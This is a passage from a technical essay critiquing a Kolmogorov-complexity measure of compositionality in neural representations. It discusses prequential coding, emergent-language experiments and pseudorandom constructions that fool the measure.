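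Elmoznino and colleagues also claim that the ratio does more than rank systems. They call its absolute values "meaningful and interpretable" and present this as an advantage over *topological similarity*, the correlation between distances among sentences and distances among their meanings. They give the example of a communication system that scores exactly 1, and they take this to mean that it maps sentences to objects entirely arbitrarily.

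A ratio of 1 means only that K(Z|W) equals K(Z), so knowing the sentences does not shorten the description of the vectors, as would happen if the two were unrelated. A holistic mapping can score well above 1 in a sample with many repetitions, because each sentence identifies its vector exactly, which saves far more bits than the table requires. A mapping that follows a simple rule can also score close to 1 if its vectors are noisy enough.

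An absolute score is meaningful only relative to a particular sample. A score of 7.7 means that describing the vectors takes 7.7 times as many bits without the sentences as with them. To decide whether that indicates a rule, a reader needs to calculate what a plain table would have scored on the same sample, which requires N, the number of distinct sentences, the width of the vectors, the noise and the rounding. In the noise-free example with 10,000 samples, a plain table also scores 7.7, so that score is no evidence of a rule.

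### Measures that stop growing

Several later measures avoid the problem by separating what a learner has to learn once from what it has to correct each time. Whitney and colleagues' *surplus description length* adds up the bits a learner uses beyond a chosen level of error, so ordinary noise does not make the total grow forever. Donoway and colleagues' *excess description length* instead subtracts the error the trained model still makes on new data, which a researcher can measure directly.

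In the noise-free example, a learner that memorizes each sentence on first sight would have an excess description length of about 8,900 bits once every sentence had appeared. A learner that found the joining rule immediately would have about 556 bits. More samples would change neither number. Donoway and colleagues also suggest dividing by the number of examples to compare learning efficiency across datasets, but the result would then depend on N again. The table's excess would be 0.89 bits per sample at 10,000 samples and 0.089 at 100,000.

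They also prove that random labels have an expected excess description length of zero, but the proof assumes that labels are drawn afresh for every example, so nothing memorized in training helps later. This result doesn't cover lookup tables, which give the same answer whenever a sentence recurs. A table's rows help with new data drawn from the same 64 sentences, so they count toward the excess description length.

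These measures also lose the numerator's protection against trivial representations. A constant representation requires almost no learning, so it would look simpler than any useful language. *Epiplexity*, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines as the information in the model that gives the shortest description within a limit on computation, similarly separates structure from random bits. But it measures the amount of structure regardless of its purpose, so a large value need not indicate a compositional rule.

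Elmoznino has since changed his definition. In a 2025 blog post, he calls the ratio "a previous attempt of mine" and argues that a program is not more compositional than its parts if it merely uses the same library of functions for longer. The ratio violates this principle because more samples from the same noise-free mapping always raise the score.

The 2026 paper by Elmoznino and colleagues turns the principle into a formula. It divides an object x into two parts, finds the simplest model that best compresses each part and the whole, and measures

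C(x_a, x_b → x) = K(m_x | m_a, m_b),

the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole given the models of the parts. If each half of a sample already reveals the full mapping, the whole needs no new model and the score is zero. The paper states this explicitly for independent samples from a fixed process: once there are enough observations to determine the process, further ones add no structure. Joining two samples of 10,000 would therefore add nothing in the two-word example, whether the mapping is a table or a rule.

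The new definition no longer rewards repetition, but it does not test for lookup tables. According to the paper, a block of code that occurs once in each of two programs becomes worth storing as a function only when the programs are joined, and it then counts as new compositional structure. An arbitrary vector that occurs once in each half of a sample would seem to count as compositional structure for the same reason.

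## Measuring the charge by predicting the next example

The scores for the two-word sentences came from formulas for data whose generating program is known. Nobody has such a program for a trained network, and codes for the weights can be thousands of times too long. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore estimate K(Z|W) with *prequential coding*, which doesn't encode the weights. A network predicts each example before training on it, and the code length depends only on how good those predictions are.

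### One example at a time

Imagine a sender who has the vectors and a receiver who has only the sentences. They start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure, down to the random seed. The sender transmits the first vector uncompressed, and both train their networks on it. The networks now give some probability p to the second vector, so the sender can encode it in −log₂ p bits. Once the receiver has decoded it, both train on the first two vectors and move on to the third. The total length of the message is

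L = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(zᵢ | wᵢ),

where the sum runs over all N examples and pᵢ₋₁ is the prediction of a network trained on the first i − 1. At the end, the receiver can train the final network on the complete dataset. The message has therefore delivered both the vectors and the semantics function, although it doesn't contain a single weight.

The four colour-shape pairs illustrate this for an ideal learner, which uses all the information in earlier examples and treats the remaining possibilities as equally likely. Suppose it starts with the rule that each vector in the joined column is a colour piece followed by a shape piece. "Red circle" takes 12 bits because both pieces are new. "Red square" and "blue circle" take 6 bits each because only one piece is new, and "blue square" takes none because both pieces have already appeared. The total is 24 bits, which equals the length of the list of pieces.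 In the arbitrary column, each of the four vectors takes 12 bits, and the total of 48 equals the length of the table. Repeating the same four pairs adds no bits in either column.

### Separating the function from its errors

A graph of the bits per example against the number of examples already seen usually falls and then levels off. The area under this curve is the total code length. Noise keeps the curve above zero however long training continues, so the area below the final level represents the remaining error. The area above that level represents the cost of the function. Marty and colleagues write this cost as

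K(f) ≈ Σ [ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(zᵢ | wᵢ) + log₂ p_N(zᵢ | wᵢ) ],

where p_N is the prediction of the final network. On this account, a simple function is one that a network learns from few examples.

For a memorized table, the split between function and error depends on how the researcher measures the final level. Take the earlier sample of 10,000 eight-word sentences, nearly all different, each with its own random 139-bit vector. A network that memorizes them reproduces every vector it has seen, but encoding the next one still takes 139 bits. Elmoznino and colleagues use the lowest point of the curve as the final level. The curve here is flat, so all 1.39 million bits count as error and the function appears to take no bits to describe. The formula above instead uses the final network's errors on its training examples. Those errors are zero, so all 1.39 million bits count toward describing the function.

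The compositionality ratio avoids this problem because its denominator includes both parts, so the 1.39 million bits lower the score whichever part they are counted in. But someone who reports only the estimated K(f) could give an enormous table a length of zero.

### How loose the bound is

The total is an upper bound on the combined length of the data and the function, because prequential coding is only one way to compress them. Elmoznino and colleagues expect the bound to be tight when the learner needs few examples to produce a final network that predicts well. Strictly, the receiver also needs a description of the learner, so *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) adds K(T), the length of the learning algorithm T, before treating the total as a bound on the complexity of the data. T is a short program for a standard network with random starting weights, but for a pretrained network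 it can include everything learned in pretraining.

The idea comes from work by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied it to deep networks to find out whether models with so many parameters compress their data at all. They encoded the labels of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set, which take 199,000 bits if all ten digits are equally likely. Prequential coding took 4,100 bits, compared with 22,200 for the best variational code for the weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, it reduced the labels from 166,000 bits to 45,300.

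Blier and Ollivier also describe a weakness called the *catch-up phenomenon*. A large network trained on very few examples can assign high probability to wrong answers, so its first predictions may take more bits than guessing. One of their networks predicted better than guessing on CIFAR-10 after about 1,000 images, but its total number of bits did not fall below that of guessing until about 5,000. They reduced the problem by letting the code switch between models, including copies of one model trained for different lengths of time.

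This weakness can make memorization appear to take more bits than the table itself. If a network has memorized 50 sentences of the 64-object language and gives the right object for the next sentence a probability of only 1/1,000, encoding that object takes about ten bits instead of six.

Several papers from 2026 examine how accurate the method is. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes the argument for separating structure from noise as heuristic and compares the result with a more rigorous alternative, *requential coding*, in which a student network learns from artificial data generated by a trained teacher network. The code length depends on how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's at each step, so it excludes the randomness in the data. Prequential estimates of the model's length were typically larger than requential ones, but the two correlated well across datasets.

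The message encodes only labels, not weights, so Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* what the bits above the final level measure. They call the number of these bits the *regret* and calculate the final level from the training data. They prove that if training is deterministic, the average regret is at least the average description length of the final weights, in a code suited to the weights that the same training procedure tends to produce.

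The theorem requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as an observer who knows how training works could give them after seeing the inputs and the weights. Yang and colleagues note that this condition fails when a network underfits. It also fails under strong memorization, where the weights almost identify the labels. A network that has stored a small table is close to that case, so the theorem does not guarantee that the regret covers the table's full length.

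Their experiments are more encouraging. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance, a common symptom of memorization. Some of this correlation is expected, because the regret itself compares errors on unseen examples with errors on training examples. Three of the 99 networks trained on a harder dataset had a negative regret, even though a length cannot be negative. All three had badly underfitted their data.

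Marty and colleagues provide a more direct test, because their benchmark includes a list that a network can only memorize. Networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image also carried a watermark from a bank of random patterns, which helped to predict the label. A larger bank gave the network more to memorize and raised the estimated code length of the function that used the watermarks. An ideal compressor would therefore need more training images before switching from the digit's shape to the watermarks. Across all their experiments, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes predicted from prequential code lengths, although a correlation does not establish that the estimates were right in absolute terms.

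### The cost of new and repeated sentences

Two ideal learners receive sentences in random order from the earlier language for 64 objects, which has eight possible words in each of two positions. They have to predict the object each sentence describes. The memorizer has no information about an object until it has seen that object's sentence, so it needs six bits for each new sentence and none for a repeat. The rule learner uses the fact that each word determines one attribute, so it needs three bits the first time a word appears in a given position and none after that.

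After n sentences, the next object costs the memorizer 6 × (63/64)ⁿ bits on average, and the rule learner 6 × (7/8)ⁿ.

| Sentences seen | Next object, memorizer | Next object, rule learner | Total so far, memorizer | Total so far, rule learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 56 | 35 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 0.01 | 209 | 48 |
| 100 | 1.2 | under 0.001 | 304 | 48 |
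| 300 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | 381 | 48 |

The memorizer's total stops growing at 384 bits, the size of the table, and the rule learner's stops at 2 × 8 × 3 = 48 bits. If the memorizer were restricted to one-to-one codes, it would need only the 296 bits found earlier by counting.

Prequential coding therefore adds bits for a table mainly while new sentences are still arriving. After 300 sentences, both learners predict almost perfectly, so only the area under the earlier part of the curve, not the final error, distinguishes them.

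### An emergent language for 64 objects

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the estimator on languages that neural networks had invented. Two networks play a reference game, in which a speaker sees an object and sends a two-word sentence, and a listener uses the sentence to identify the object. The networks are trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded for success. Any one-to-one code wins the game, whether or not it follows a rule, so the game itself gives compositional languages no advantage.

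In half of the comparison, the networks also went through iterated learning. Each new speaker, an ordinary neural network, trains on its predecessor's sentences for only a limited time, then plays the game with a new listener before teaching the next generation. A language that networks learn slowly is likely to change between generations. Elmoznino and colleagues took the code and default settings from *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, which introduced this procedure in 2020 and found that it led to more structured languages.

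The agents trained on all 64 objects, so the experiment did not test whether they could name new ones. After that training, a separate scoring network learned to predict objects from the speaker's 3,200 sentences, 50 for each object. To save time, Elmoznino and colleagues retrained this network after every 50 sentence-object pairs instead of after every pair, and they used 400 pairs as a validation set to decide when to stop each round of training. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

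The languages that had gone through iterated learning scored higher, as Elmoznino and colleagues expected. The languages without it scored exactly 1, which the researchers interpret as a sign of an arbitrary mapping.

The higher score for iterated learning is reasonable evidence that the estimator ranks languages correctly, but the test is not fully independent. Iterated learning selects languages that new networks learn quickly, and prequential code length measures how quickly a new network learns a language. The speaker maps objects to sentences while the scoring network maps sentences to objects, but a method that favours fast learning should still shorten a code based on learning speed.

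### What a score of 1 depends on

Elmoznino and colleagues count six bits for each of the 64 objects, which gives a numerator of 384 bits. With this numerator, the ideal memorizer scores 384/384 = 1 and the ideal rule learner scores 384/48 = 8. The published score of 1 equals the ideal memorizer's score, which supports their interpretation.

However, the scoring network learned from 3,200 pairs, not 64. If the numerator covered every pair, it would be 3,200 × 6 = 19,200 bits, and the two learners would score 50 and 400. The mapping that scored 1 would seem highly compositional, although the language and the network had not changed.

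Counting each object once stops repetition from raising the score. A table for a noise-free language scores 1 whether the speaker produces one sentence per object or a thousand. But the numerator and the denominator are then computed on different datasets, and the bits added by any lasting error still grow with the number of pairs. Suppose the speaker uses the same sentence for two objects. The scoring network can never determine which one is meant, so each of the 100 pairs involved takes one more bit, which adds 100 bits to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. A rule with a few ambiguous words could therefore score as low as an unambiguous table.

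The chunk size of 50 also makes a large difference. The network learns nothing until the end of a chunk, so the first 50 pairs take 50 × 6 = 300 bits for any learner if the sender treats all objects as equally likely. By then the rule learner has seen nearly every word in both positions and needs almost no more bits. The memorizer still gets sentences it hasn't seen and needs about 550 bits in all.

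The order of the pairs matters even more. If the 50 sentences for each object stayed together, every chunk would contain a single object. The memorizer would then find each chunk entirely new and pay the full price for all 50 repeats. This table gives the ideal totals for 3,200 pairs and the scores that would follow from each numerator:

| How the pairs arrive | Memorizer | Rule learner | Scores with 384 bits | Scores with 19,200 bits |
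|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, one at a time | 384 bits | 48 bits | 1 and 8 | 50 and 400 |
| Random order, chunks of 50 | about 550 | about 300 | 0.70 and 1.28 | 35 and 64 |
| One object per chunk | 19,200 | 2,400 | 0.02 and 0.16 | 1 and 8 |

Some of these scores are below 1. The definition does not allow this, because extra sentences cannot make the shortest program longer. An estimate can fall below 1 because its numerator is a fixed number while its denominator is an upper bound.

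The paper does not state the order of the pairs or how it counts the first chunk. If the order was random and the first chunk counted in full, a score of 1 would mean a code length of 384 bits. That is closer to the ideal rule learner's 300 bits than to the ideal memorizer's 550, so the language could not be a pure table. With other ways of ordering and counting, the same score would be more consistent with a pure table. The comparison between the two kinds of language is more reliable than the absolute score because both went through the same procedure.

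The paper also does not say whether the validation pairs repeat sentences from the training pairs. In a random split they almost certainly would, because 400 pairs drawn from 3,200 are very likely to include all 64 objects. Early in the process, many validation sentences would still be new to the network, so stopping at the best validation score would favour a network that generalizes. Once the network had seen every sentence, a lookup table and a rule would do equally well on the validation set. If the pairs were sorted by object, the last 400 would be all the sentences for eight objects, and a memorizer could never do well on them.

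The validation set also provides information that the receiver does not have. To reproduce the training, the receiver must know when to stop each round. Choosing one of 100 possible stopping points takes about 6.6 bits, and 2,800 pairs in chunks of 50 require 55 rounds of training. Sending all the stopping points could take about 365 bits, nearly as much as the whole table. For a large dataset, that many extra bits would be negligible.

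### Captions in four languages

The experiment on natural language is very different in scale. Elmoznino and colleagues took 414,010 English image captions, one per image, and used a translation model to produce French, Spanish, German and Japanese versions. A pretrained encoder with 278 million parameters then turned each sentence into a vector to represent its meaning. They scored only the four translated languages, leaving out English because the encoder had probably seen far more English text than text in other languages.

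A plain table gains very little on such data because it helps only when an entire caption recurs. If a fraction r of the captions repeat earlier ones, the table can score at most 1/(1 − r), which is about 1.05 with 5 per cent repeats. A network can do much better only by using what captions have in common, but it need not learn a rule for combining words. Many captions are near-duplicates, so a network could also shorten the code by returning the vector of the most similar caption it had seen.

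The chunks are also less of a problem with a large dataset. The first chunk has 1,000 captions, about 0.25 per cent of the total, whereas 50 untrained predictions in the 64-object experiment could account for most of the code length. Later boundaries are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each roughly one and a half times the one before, so most of the retraining happens where the network improves fastest. The last chunk still contains about a third of the captions. They are all encoded by a network that is no longer being trained, which makes the total somewhat too long for every language.

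Elmoznino and colleagues assume that K(Z) is the same for every language because linguists commonly hold that languages are equally expressive. The relative scores then depend only on the code lengths, so a language whose code is 10 per cent shorter scores about 11 per cent higher. But the vectors for each language come from the encoder, and they warn that both the encoder and the translation model may handle some languages better than others. If the encoder gave one language less detailed vectors, its true K(Z) would be lower. Its code would probably be shorter too, so with the numerator fixed, the loss of detail would raise its score.

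The code also leaves out the meanings of individual words. Since about 400,000 captions are too few to learn a full vocabulary, the scoring network kept the encoder's pretrained word vectors and relearned only the later layers. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the code length of the sentence vectors given the word vectors, not given the words alone. In the terms of *In-context learning and Occam's razor*, the word vectors are part of the learner, whose length K(T) was not counted. If the joining rule is simple, the word entries make up almost all of the semantics function, so leaving them out would remove most of K(f).

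The scoring network has the same architecture as the encoder that produced the vectors, so with the encoder's weights it would reproduce every vector exactly. The code length measures how quickly a partly reset network recovers the encoder's mapping. The encoder computes vectors for sentences it has never seen, so that mapping is not a table of whole captions in any of the four languages. The experiment compares the languages but includes no arbitrary mapping for the estimator to detect.

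## Arbitrary mappings that still score as compositional

A holistic mapping scores well above 1 when a sample repeats its sentences often enough. It can also do so without repetition if its table takes up few bits in the semantics function. This can happen when the sentences themselves encode the table's contents, when a short program generates them, or when the researcher leaves them out of the count. The constructions below are derived from the definition and use round figures for code length, although the first has a close precedent in algorithmic information theory.

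### Spelling out the digits

Consider 1,000 vectors of 16 coordinates, where each coordinate is a whole number from 0 to 255 chosen independently and uniformly at random. Each coordinate takes 8 bits, so the vectors take 128,000 bits in all, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that can generate them.

A program of the kind the ratio assumes can put those bits in either the corrections or the sentences. If its language has only one word, every sentence is the same and takes no bits to state. The function f then returns one spread-out distribution for all the vectors, and the corrections take 128,000 bits. The program can instead use a vocabulary of 256 words, one for each number, and write every vector as a sentence of 16 words. Then f only replaces each word with its number, the sentences take 128,000 bits, and no corrections are needed.

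A program can also spell out some coordinates and leave the rest to the corrections. If f takes 200 bits in every case, all these programs have the same total length, but their scores are very different:

| Coordinates spelled out | Sentence bits | Correction bits | C(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 128,000 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 120,000 | 8,000 | 15.6 |
| 16 | 128,000 | 0 | 641 |

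One program's instructions might be a few dozen bits longer than another's, but differences that small don't count in the theory. Requiring the shortest program therefore fixes K(Z) at about 128,000 bits without fixing C(Z).

The table assumes that f can return any distribution. Elmoznino and colleagues restrict it to Normal distributions for simplicity, which breaks the tie in favour of the highest score. A Normal distribution fits equally likely numbers badly, so correcting a coordinate takes about 8.25 bits instead of 8. Over 16,000 coordinates, the corrections take about 4,100 bits more than spelling out the sentences, so the shortest program spells out everything, and a matrix of coin tosses scores 641. If the coordinates themselves follow a Normal distribution, the tie returns, because the language can give the number words the same probabilities.

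The estimator that Elmoznino and colleagues sketch for C(Z) has the same weakness. It trains an encoder and a decoder to minimize the sum of the sentence bits and the correction bits. Moving a bit from one to the other leaves that sum unchanged, so the result could depend mostly on how many words the network's design allows. Elmoznino and colleagues do warn that estimates might be sensitive to architecture, training settings and the amount of data.

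Elmoznino and colleagues argue that smooth, continuous representations should score low, because discrete sentences can only approximate a continuous vector and large corrections must remain. This is true of exact real numbers, but the definition applies to rounded ones, and a sentence can specify a rounded vector exactly. Each extra decimal digit adds about 3.3 bits per coordinate, and those bits can go in the sentence as easily as in the correction. The argument would work if sentences had a maximum length. If a sentence had room for only 4 of the 16 numbers, for example, the coin-toss matrix would score about 1.33. But the definition sets no maximum, and if it did, the score would depend on the maximum chosen.

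One could defend the ratio's high score as correct, but the same defense would apply to any array of rounded numbers, including the continuous representations that are supposed to score low. The defense is that the vectors really are combinations of 16 independent parts. Each number word controls one coordinate and has the same effect in every sentence, just like the words in the joining rule that Elmoznino and colleagues treat as a clear case of compositionality.

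### A table inside the language

The same freedom affects lookup tables directly. In the earlier example with 64 two-word sentences, the holistic mapping needed a table of about 8,900 bits, and the joining rule needed about 556 bits of word pieces. With 1,000 noise-free samples, the holistic mapping scored 1.67 and the joining rule scored 11.8.

If spelled-out vectors replace the two-word sentences, the new language allows only 64 sentences, each consisting of the 16 numbers of one vector. The description of the language, p_w, has to list them, which takes the same 8,900 bits as before. Picking one of the 64 still takes six bits per sample, and f is again a 200-bit function that turns words into numbers. The program is about as long as the original, but the table has moved from K(f), which is in both the numerator and the denominator, to K(p_w), which is only in the numerator. The score becomes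 (8,900 + 6,000 + 200) / 200, or about 75.

If the joining rule's pieces also move into the language, its score becomes (556 + 6,000 + 200) / 200, or about 34. The arbitrary mapping's longer table then makes it score more than twice as high as the regular one.

One possible repair is to choose the lowest-scoring program when several are equally short. With Normal corrections, this would restore the original scores of 1.67 and 11.8. It would not help with the coin-toss matrix, because the spelled-out program is thousands of bits shorter.

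In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi describes a similar shift in the general theory of two-part codes. He divides the shortest description of some data into a model of the regularities and a remainder that holds the accidents. If any program can serve as the model, a single general-purpose interpreter of practically zero length can be the model for everything, and the real model moves into the remainder. Vitányi avoids this by requiring the model to be a *total* function, one that halts with an output for every input.

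That requirement doesn't repair the compositionality ratio, because the function that turns words into numbers already halts on every input. Vitányi himself describes random strings with a model that copies its input, which is almost the same program as the digit speller. In his theory the copied digits are accidental information, whereas in C(Z) they are sentences and raise the score.

C^L(Z) prevents this by fixing the language in advance. If the supplied sentences have two words each and are unrelated to the coin tosses, no program can add digits to them, so all 128,000 bits must appear in f or in the corrections. Both are in the denominator, so the score is 1. The lookup table must also stay in f. A researcher could still supply sentences that already contain the digits, but anyone who read them would notice.

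### A million vectors from one key

Fixing the language does not help if a short program can generate the table. Ten words and six positions give a million possible sentences, which we can number from 0 to 999,999 by reading each word as a digit. Let f encrypt each sentence's number with a secret key and convert the result into 16 coordinates of about 8.69 bits each. The table of vectors would take about 139 million bits to write out, while the encryption program and its key might take 4,000 bits.

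The vectors look unrelated because changing one word of a sentence gives the cipher a different number to encrypt, which changes all 16 coordinates unpredictably. No word has a stable effect, so someone who had seen all but one of the sentences containing "blue" could not predict what "blue" contributes to the last one.

Suppose the sample contains each sentence once, in random order. Each sentence takes about 19.9 bits to state, so the whole sample takes 19.9 million. A program that stored the full table would score 1 + 19.9/139, or about 1.14. The program with the cipher scores 1 + 19,900,000/4,000, or about 5,000. The cipher program is shorter by almost 139 million bits, so no additive constant could change which is shorter. C^L(Z) is also about 5,000, because the sentences were fixed from the start.

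A real joining rule would have a description length in the same range as the cipher's, although only the rule gives the individual words a meaning. If each coordinate depended on a single word, the rule would need ten values for each of 16 coordinates, which take about 1,390 bits, plus instructions for joining them.

Cryptographers call such a function a *pseudorandom function*. Anyone with the key can compute any entry quickly, but without it, an efficient algorithm does practically no better than chance at telling the table from a truly random one, even after looking up as many entries as it has time for. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the example of JAX, a numerical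 computing library that generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the random seed as the key.

The trick works only for tables longer than the program. At 139 bits per vector, the full table becomes longer than a 4,000-bit program at about 29 sentences. Encryption would save nothing for the language with 64 objects, whose entire table took 384 bits.

### What an efficient learner can find

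A neural network trained on the encrypted vectors would almost certainly fail to discover the key. Training is an efficient procedure, so if it could predict new entries noticeably better than chance, it would break the cipher. A prequential code would therefore use about 139 bits for each new sentence, or about 139 million bits in total. If the researcher also estimated the numerator with trained networks, it too would be about 139 million bits, and the estimated score would be 1.

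The definition and its estimator thus give values that differ by a factor of about 5,000, and most people would probably prefer the estimator's. In this case, prequential coding identifies the mapping as arbitrary only because it badly overestimates the length of f.

Limiting the program's running time would not fix the definition, because ciphers are fast. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points this out for versions of Kolmogorov complexity that count only fast programs. Epiplexity, the length of the best efficient model, avoids the problem because the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the data on average over random draws. When the key is random, the model has to be chosen before the key is drawn, so the model cannot contain the key. The bits that the model leaves unexplained are the *time-bounded entropy*.

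Under these conditions, the paper proves that pseudorandom data look almost exactly like coin tosses. If a generator G stretches a key of k bits into n bits, the time-bounded entropy H and the epiplexity S satisfy

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant and ε is the negligible advantage that an efficient algorithm can have in recognizing the output. Ordinary Shannon entropy, which places no limit on computation, is only k bits, the length of the key. For the encrypted table, nearly all 139 million bits would count as random, and almost none as structure that an efficient learner could acquire.

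The best defense of the ratio is that the encrypted mapping is simple, even though it looks random. The digits of π also look random, yet a short program prints them, and few people would call them arbitrary. Unlike a list of idioms, the cipher lets anyone with the key work out the meaning of a sentence that nobody has used before, because a fixed rule determines the meaning from all the words and their order.

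This reply makes sense if compositionality depends only on the mapping, not on who has to learn it. A learner with unlimited time would find the rule from few examples. If it knew the cipher and lacked only a 256-bit key, two vectors would contain enough bits to identify the right key, though the learner might have to try 2^256 keys to find it.

But Elmoznino and colleagues also argue that a simple f will generalize to new sentences, and they hypothesize that representations with a high C(Z) will support better compositional generalization. In the encrypted table, f does generalize, but no efficient learner can find f from examples. A high C(Z) therefore does not guarantee that a network or a brain would benefit from the structure.

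Examining a table also cannot rule out a hidden key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any given system of axioms has a limit L, and no proof within the system can show that a particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L. For typical choices of machine, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. Nearly all tables of 139 million bits are incompressible, but nobody can prove this of any particular one. When researchers call a real mapping arbitrary, they mean that they have found no short rule for it.

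### Tables that nobody counts

The remaining construction leaves the table as it is and changes what the researcher counts. The simplest way to do this is to move the table into the programming language. Suppose the language has a built-in command that returns the vector for any of the 64 sentences in the holistic mapping. Calling this command takes perhaps 20 bits. With 1,000 noise-free samples, the score rises from 1.67 to 1 + 6,000/20, or about 300.

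Elmoznino and colleagues consider this problem overblown because switching languages changes a description length by at most a constant. In this example, however, an ordinary language has to include the table to simulate the special command, so the constant is about 8,900 bits, as large as the quantity in dispute. They also propose using only "reasonable" languages, without commands made for particular objects. That excludes the example, but it relies on the researcher's judgement rather than on the theorem.

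Codes for neural networks have the same loophole. Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code *universal* if its shortest description of any dataset is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. We can add one bit to the front of a universal code. If the bit is 1, the model is a particular network that contains our table, and it needs no further description. If the bit is 0, the original code follows. Every other model now takes only one more bit to describe, so the new code is still universal. Universality therefore does little to prevent a code from having a table built in, even one that takes a single bit to describe.

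The usual safeguard is to choose the language before seeing the data. If coin tosses then determine an 8,900-bit table, the chance that any program in that language shortens it by 100 bits or more is below 1 in 2^99. It is therefore practically impossible for the language to have the table built in by accident.

A pretrained network offers no such assurance, because its training data may already have included the mapping even if a researcher chose the network before running the experiment. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a network as large as the 278-million-parameter caption encoder could store about a billion bits, roughly seven times what the million-sentence table requires. If f were a network that had already memorized that table, it would predict every vector from the start, so the denominator would be close to zero and the score would have practically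 no upper limit.

Counting the full size of the weights, 8.9 billion bits, would not help, because both the table and any rule would be negligible by comparison. It is more reasonable to treat the score as conditional, measuring how much someone who already has the network would still need to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines conditional versions of its measures, partly to find out what new data would add to a pretrained language model. A conditional score can be used for that purpose, but not to determine whether the network already contains a rule or a list.

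### Separating structure from randomness

The definition that Elmoznino proposed in August 2025 to replace the ratio depends less on where a program puts its bits. It builds on *sophistication*, an idea of Kolmogorov's for measuring only the structured part of the information in an object. For an object x, consider all the models m that take part in an optimal two-part code, so that the length of the model, K(m), and the remaining bits, ℓ_m(x), add up to K(x). The simplest of them is

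m_x = argmin { K(m) : K(m) + ℓ_m(x) = K(x) }.

The sophistication of x is K(m_x), the length of the model m_x. A million ones and a million coin tosses both have low sophistication, because "always print 1" and "toss a fair coin" are short models, but their Kolmogorov complexities differ by about a million bits.

The formula for new structure compares this model of the whole with the corresponding models of its parts, x_a and x_b. Elmoznino and Lajoie, in *Defining and quantifying compositional structure*, call x compositional with respect to those parts when

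K(m_x | m_{x_a}, m_{x_b}) > 0.

Two unrelated parts score about zero because their models can simply be placed side by side.

This definition removes the need to choose between a score of 1 and a score of 641 for the coin-toss matrix. The simplest optimal model is "draw every coordinate at random from 0 to 255", whether a program writes the results as sentences or as corrections. Each half of the matrix has the same model as the whole, so the new structure is about zero.

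The lookup table also loses its high score, but so does the rule. The simplest optimal model of the 64-sentence samples can be "choose 64 random vectors, then keep repeating them in random order", which omits the table and might take a few hundred bits. The 8,900 bits that identify the actual vectors then count as accidental information, and the total length stays the same. The joining rule's 556 bits of random pieces can move out of the model in the same way. The measure then compares only two short sets of instructions and leaves out the large difference in length between table and rule. Similarly, an arbitrary vector that occurs once in each half of a sample adds only the few bits needed to state that something recurs.

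For the encrypted vectors, the result depends on the size of the parts. If each half contains 500,000 vectors, the best model of either half already includes the cipher, and joining them adds almost nothing. If each half contains 20 vectors, the best model of either half leaves the cipher out, because listing the vectors takes about 2,780 bits, while the cipher and the 20 sentences take about 4,400. Listing all 40 vectors takes 5,560 bits, but the cipher and the 40 sentences take only about 4,800. The best model of the whole therefore includes the cipher, and nearly 4,000 bits of new compositional structure appear when the halves are joined. A joining rule would add fewer bits, even if all its word pieces counted.

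In their 2026 paper, Elmoznino and colleagues apply the comparison recursively to build a profile of structure at many scales. An ideal profile of the encrypted table would therefore show a burst of structure at around 40 vectors. A practical estimate probably would not show it, because training a network would not uncover the cipher. Elmoznino says that the definition can be estimated but never measured exactly.

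Unlike the compositionality ratio, the new definition at least limits how much credit a generated table can get. Vitányi proves that an object's sophistication never exceeds its Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) similarly concludes that any string with high effective complexity, a related measure of an object's regularities, must also have high Kolmogorov complexity. A program of about 4,000 bits can print all the encrypted vectors in the order of their sentences, so the sophistication of that list cannot be much higher than 4,000 bits.

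Researchers still dispute whether sophistication is well defined. Vitányi finds that three different classes of model (finite sets, probability distributions and total functions) assign an object the same amount of structure, apart from a small logarithmic term. *Two problems for sophistication* (2015) argues that many existing versions are unsound and that an objective measure may be impossible. One difficulty is that lengths are defined only up to a constant, so the definition of "optimal" has to allow a margin, and a small change in that margin can select a very different model. The length of m_x also depends on the programming language, so a table built into the language adds nothing to that length.

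## Tests that separate a stored table from a rule

A table and a rule can receive the same score, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the data or the semantics function changes. A researcher can withhold some sentences, shuffle the meanings, restrict the function or enlarge the vocabulary, and then see which predictions are correct.

### New combinations of familiar words

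The most direct test is to fit f on some of the sentences and score it on others that combine familiar words in new ways. Elmoznino and colleagues note that researchers who don't limit f often report how well it does on new sentences instead, which can serve as a proxy for its simplicity.

In the language for 64 objects, which has eight words in each of two positions, a test can withhold 16 of the 64 sentences. A learner that has found the rule will identify all 16 missing objects, because it has seen both words of each withheld sentence in other sentences. A learner with a table has no row for the withheld sentences and has to guess. If it guesses among all 64 objects, each guess has a 1 in 64 chance of being right, so it will probably get none of the 16. If it knows that no two sentences share an object, it can rule out the 48 objects it has seen and will get one right on average.

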